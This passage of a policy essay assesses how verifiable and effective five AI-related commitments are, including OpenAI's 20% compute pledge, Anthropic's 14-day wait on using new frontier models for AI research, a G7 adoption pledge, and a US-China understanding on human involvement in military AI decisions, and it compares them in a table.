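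The numerator is also easy to game. Training a chatbot to follow instructions is alignment research in a loose sense, so OpenAI could count work that it needed for its products anyway. It could also give the researchers old chips, or chips that would otherwise sit idle at weekends.

Inputs are usually the easiest part of a logframe to verify. A donor can check how many vaccines a health ministry bought because the donor pays the invoices. Outside monitors can't count on the same check for OpenAI, which pays its own invoices and doesn't have to show them to anybody.

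The four-year period adds another difficulty because it does not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could have argued in 2024 that it intended to provide most of the computing power later. AI companies have also bought so many chips since 2023 that a fifth of what OpenAI had then may now be a small amount. The company may even have used that much on alignment by now, without the team it made the promise about.

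A better promise would have set yearly amounts and let an auditor see both the team's computing use and OpenAI's July 2023 total. OpenAI could have promised the team 5% of that total in each of the four years, with both amounts measured in hours of use on a stated type of chip. The auditor could then have published a result such as "4.1% in the first year" without revealing how many chips OpenAI owned. The public would have learned of a shortfall by the summer of 2024 without relying on leaks.

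The link to lower risk was plausible, since experiments on large models need a lot of computing power. But it assumed that the researchers were short of chips rather than ideas, and that other teams would use what they discovered. The team lasted less than a year, which is too short to test those assumptions well. OpenAI lost some trust over the episode but faced no formal penalty.

OpenAI probably did not keep this promise while the team existed. But the promise cannot be verified as written, and OpenAI might still be able to claim in 2027 that it had kept it.

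### Anthropic's fourteen-day wait

Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at improving future models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait might grow longer.

The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so the process has already begun. The two-week wait also gives staff time to find problems in a model before it influences the next one.

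Amodei recommends a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days for a future law. Lifland reports what the AI Futures Project's model predicts for both:

| Length of wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress. The forecast for the longer wait also assumes, generously, that it applies to every small improvement in a model. Still, 14 days looks more useful than the two or three days the same group expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to gain. Lifland also likes the wait as practice for longer ones.

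A second possible link to lower risk is that other companies may copy the wait. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safer practices because they compete for the same staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. A monitor could count how many competitors have adopted a similar wait by, say, the end of 2027. If none had, this link would look weak.

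The wording is much clearer than OpenAI's, since anyone can count 14 days. It still leaves a few things to settle:

- **When the clock starts.** Models go through several stages of training, and staff can use an unfinished version. If researchers used one for a month before training officially ended, a 14-day wait afterwards would achieve little.
- **Which models count.** Anthropic could release five updates that each improved a model by 3%. Together they would improve it by about 16%, although perhaps none of them would count as advancing the frontier.
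- **Which research counts.** Work on making a model more reliable could be safety research, capabilities research or both.

The best indicator is the number of days between the end of training and the first use of a model for capabilities research. Its baseline should be how long Anthropic waited with earlier models. If researchers had started using the last three models after 2, 5 and 11 days (invented figures), the new rule would have added 12, 9 and 3 days. If they had normally waited three weeks for testing to finish, the rule would have added nothing.

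Only Anthropic's internal records can show when its researchers used a model. Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) raised a similar worry about the training delay. One asked whether the delay might just be a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. A whistleblower might, but relying on one is a poor substitute for checking.

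METR's staff already work inside Anthropic and have much of the access they would need. They could compare the date when training finished with the logs of research jobs. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November report were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A statement that nobody used the model for capabilities research before day 15 would not help a competitor, so Anthropic would have little reason to redact it.

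Consequences are weak for now because Anthropic can end an experiment whenever it likes without breaking its word. The wait would be more binding if Anthropic added it to the safety framework it publishes under California's law, because a breach could then lead to a fine. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time, and this would be a good way to do it.

It is too early to say whether Anthropic has kept the commitment, since less than 14 days have passed since the announcement. A few definitions and a short statement from METR after each wait could make the commitment verifiable. Its effect on risk will probably still have to be estimated by modelling.

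### A G7 pledge that scored 88%

The G7 is a group of seven rich democracies whose leaders meet every year with those of the EU. At their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, they promised to "sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized businesses, including help with access to computing power.

Researchers and students in the G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, have scored the leaders' promises every year since 1996. They work as volunteers and use public information, such as government documents and news reports. van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, describe the scale:

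| Score | Meaning | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Full compliance | 100% |
| 0 | Partial compliance, or work in progress | 50% |
| −1 | Failure to comply, or action against the commitment | 0% |

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the EU each got +1 for the AI pledge. Japan and the United States got 0. The average is therefore:

(6 × 1 + 2 × 0) ÷ 8 = +0.75

The researchers convert this to a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2, which gives 87.5%, rounded to 88%.

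The 88% is not the share of the money delivered or the share of governments that kept the promise. Only six of the eight, or 75%, fully complied. The average also doesn't show how the others fell short. If seven members had fully complied and one had done nothing, the score would still have been (7 − 1) ÷ 8, or +0.75. It is good that the researchers publish every member's score as well as the average, because readers can then distinguish two partial successes from one complete failure.

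The bottom of the scale has a similar weakness, because a government that forgets its promise and one that does the opposite both get −1. The scale also did little to separate the top-scoring pledges from the 2024 summit, since the G7 Research Group gave 16 of the 20 it assessed at least +0.88. Governments may have kept those promises very well, or the promises may have been easy.

The word "sustain" causes the most trouble in the AI pledge. A government sustains an investment by continuing to spend roughly as much as before, so checking this requires a baseline. The pledge has none, and the researchers assess actions that governments took after the summit. Suppose a government spent $100 million on these programmes in the year before the summit and $60 million in the year after, including $5 million on a new scheme. It has not sustained its investment, but a reviewer who saw the new scheme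 announced might well give it +1. A government could game the score fairly easily by announcing small schemes and quietly cutting larger ones.

Outsiders can get most of the evidence. Governments publish budgets, and opposition parties and journalists read them. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen invite corrections and say the scores can change if new material appears. The researchers also score each summit's pledges twice. The AI pledge scored +0.50 in December 2025 and +0.75 by June 2026, which suggests that some governments acted, but slowly.

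It would be hard to show that the pledge caused any of this. Governments already wanted their businesses to use AI, so many of these programmes would probably exist without the pledge. A low score carries no penalty beyond a little embarrassment.

The pledge also has very little to do with safety. Its purpose is to get more companies to use AI, which might even increase some risks. The other AI pledge the researchers scored, about using AI in energy systems, also concerned adoption and got the same +0.75. Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 70 technology commitments from the 2025 summit, of which just over 67%, or about 47, were on AI. The researchers assessed only 20 of the summit's 148 commitments on all subjects, so it is not surprising that they scored just two on AI. But the 88% is not evidence that G7 governments keep their promises on AI *safety*.

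The governments mostly kept this promise, as far as public actions can show. Reducing AI risk was not their aim in making it, so its high score doesn't show whether they reduced that risk.

### The US-China understanding on military decisions

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement.

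A monitor therefore has to start from Bessent's spoken description, which changed during the interview. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later, he said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

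The difference could matter a lot in a war. Suppose a general orders an offensive and an AI system then chooses 500 targets, which nobody reviews. This would satisfy Bessent's last version, because a human was involved in launching the operation, but it would break the first. The two presidents' agreement has no text that anyone could use to settle which version they agreed on. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

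The two governments had been more specific two months earlier. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the Chinese news agency Xinhua published a numbered list of eight results, which China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An outsider could ask both governments when the channel opened and which office answers it, but has no similar question to ask about the November understanding.

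The theory behind it is reasonable, since an officer might notice that an AI system has mistaken a civilian aircraft for a missile, or might refuse to start a war over a false alarm. But this works only if the officer has enough time, information and authority to overrule the machine. Someone who has to approve 100 targets in 50 minutes has 30 seconds for each, and will probably start approving them automatically. Either government could game the understanding by putting a person in that position and saying a human was involved.

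Good evidence would be extremely hard to get. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer or a computer approved a target. The relevant records are military secrets, and neither country is likely to let the other inspect them. Even if American spies discovered a breach, the government might not disclose it, to protect its sources.

Nobody has a baseline either. Both armed forces may already have required human approval for most of what the understanding covers, in which case it changed little. If no AI system starts a war in the next ten years, that will be weak evidence of success, because a disaster this rare might not have happened anyway. Officials have not described any consequence for a breach.

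A monitor should rate this commitment as not verifiable and keep that rating until the governments publish a text. A useful text would define "major" and specify what the human has to decide. Each government could also publish its own rules for approving targets, and the two could use the new incident channel to ask each other about suspicious events. These steps would not amount to inspection, but they would give each side something specific to accuse the other of breaking.

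The understanding may still be useful. Leaders sometimes agree on a principle first and leave the details to officials. An American official who later proposed fully autonomous weapons would also have to explain why the president's agreement with Xi no longer applied.

### Why the verdicts differ

| | Seoul deadline | OpenAI's 20% | Anthropic's wait | G7 pledge | US-China understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
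| What the party promised | An output | An input | To hold off from an activity | Mainly an input | A rule for an activity |
| Checkable wording | Yes, apart from "framework" | No: 20% of what? | Mostly, once someone defines a few terms | Partly: no amount | No: no text |
| Link to lower risk | Indirect | Plausible | Plausible but probably small | None intended | Plausible if the human has time |
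| Indicator and baseline | Frameworks published; three existed already | Share of computing power; no public baseline | Days before research use; baseline in company records | Score from −1 to +1; no spending baseline | Neither |
| Evidence for outsiders | Public documents | Leaks | Company logs, through METR | Budgets and announcements | Almost none |
| Likely gaming | New title on an old policy | Product work counted as alignment | Use of unfinished models | Small new schemes that hide cuts | Approval without real review |
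| Could anyone show an effect? | Perhaps on timing | No | Only with a model | Hardly | No |
| After a breach | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | A lower score | Nothing announced |
| Did they keep it? | 12 did, 6 did not, 2 arguable | Probably not while the team existed | Too early to say | Mostly | Nobody outside can tell |
| Did it reduce risk? | Little evidence | Little evidence | Too early to say | Not its purpose | Nobody can tell |

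Public evidence made the biggest difference to how easy the commitments were to check. OpenAI's promised input was much harder to check than the Seoul output, although an input should be easier, because the Seoul signatories had to publish their output on a website and OpenAI did not disclose its input. None of the five commitments was to an outcome, such as fewer successful attacks.

Whether a company or a government made the promise matters less for how easy it is to check. Governments made both the G7 pledge, which is among the easiest of the five to check, and the US-China understanding, which is the hardest. The difference matters more for improving verification. A company can let outside evaluators see its logs, and a government can fine it for breaking the law. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept similar measures for its armed forces.

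The promises that are easiest to check also seem to have the weakest links to reduced risk. Five hand-picked cases cannot establish a general rule, but secrecy could plausibly explain the pattern. The most dangerous decisions about AI involve commercial or military secrets, while governments and companies are happy to publish a policy or announce a grant.

A monitor with time to improve only one of the five should choose Anthropic's commitment to wait. The records presumably exist, evaluators are already on site, and the necessary changes would take a page or two of definitions. Improving OpenAI's promise would require the company to disclose a three-year-old number to an auditor, which is also easy if the company is willing. The US-China understanding matters most if it works, but a monitor can do very little with it until somebody writes it down.
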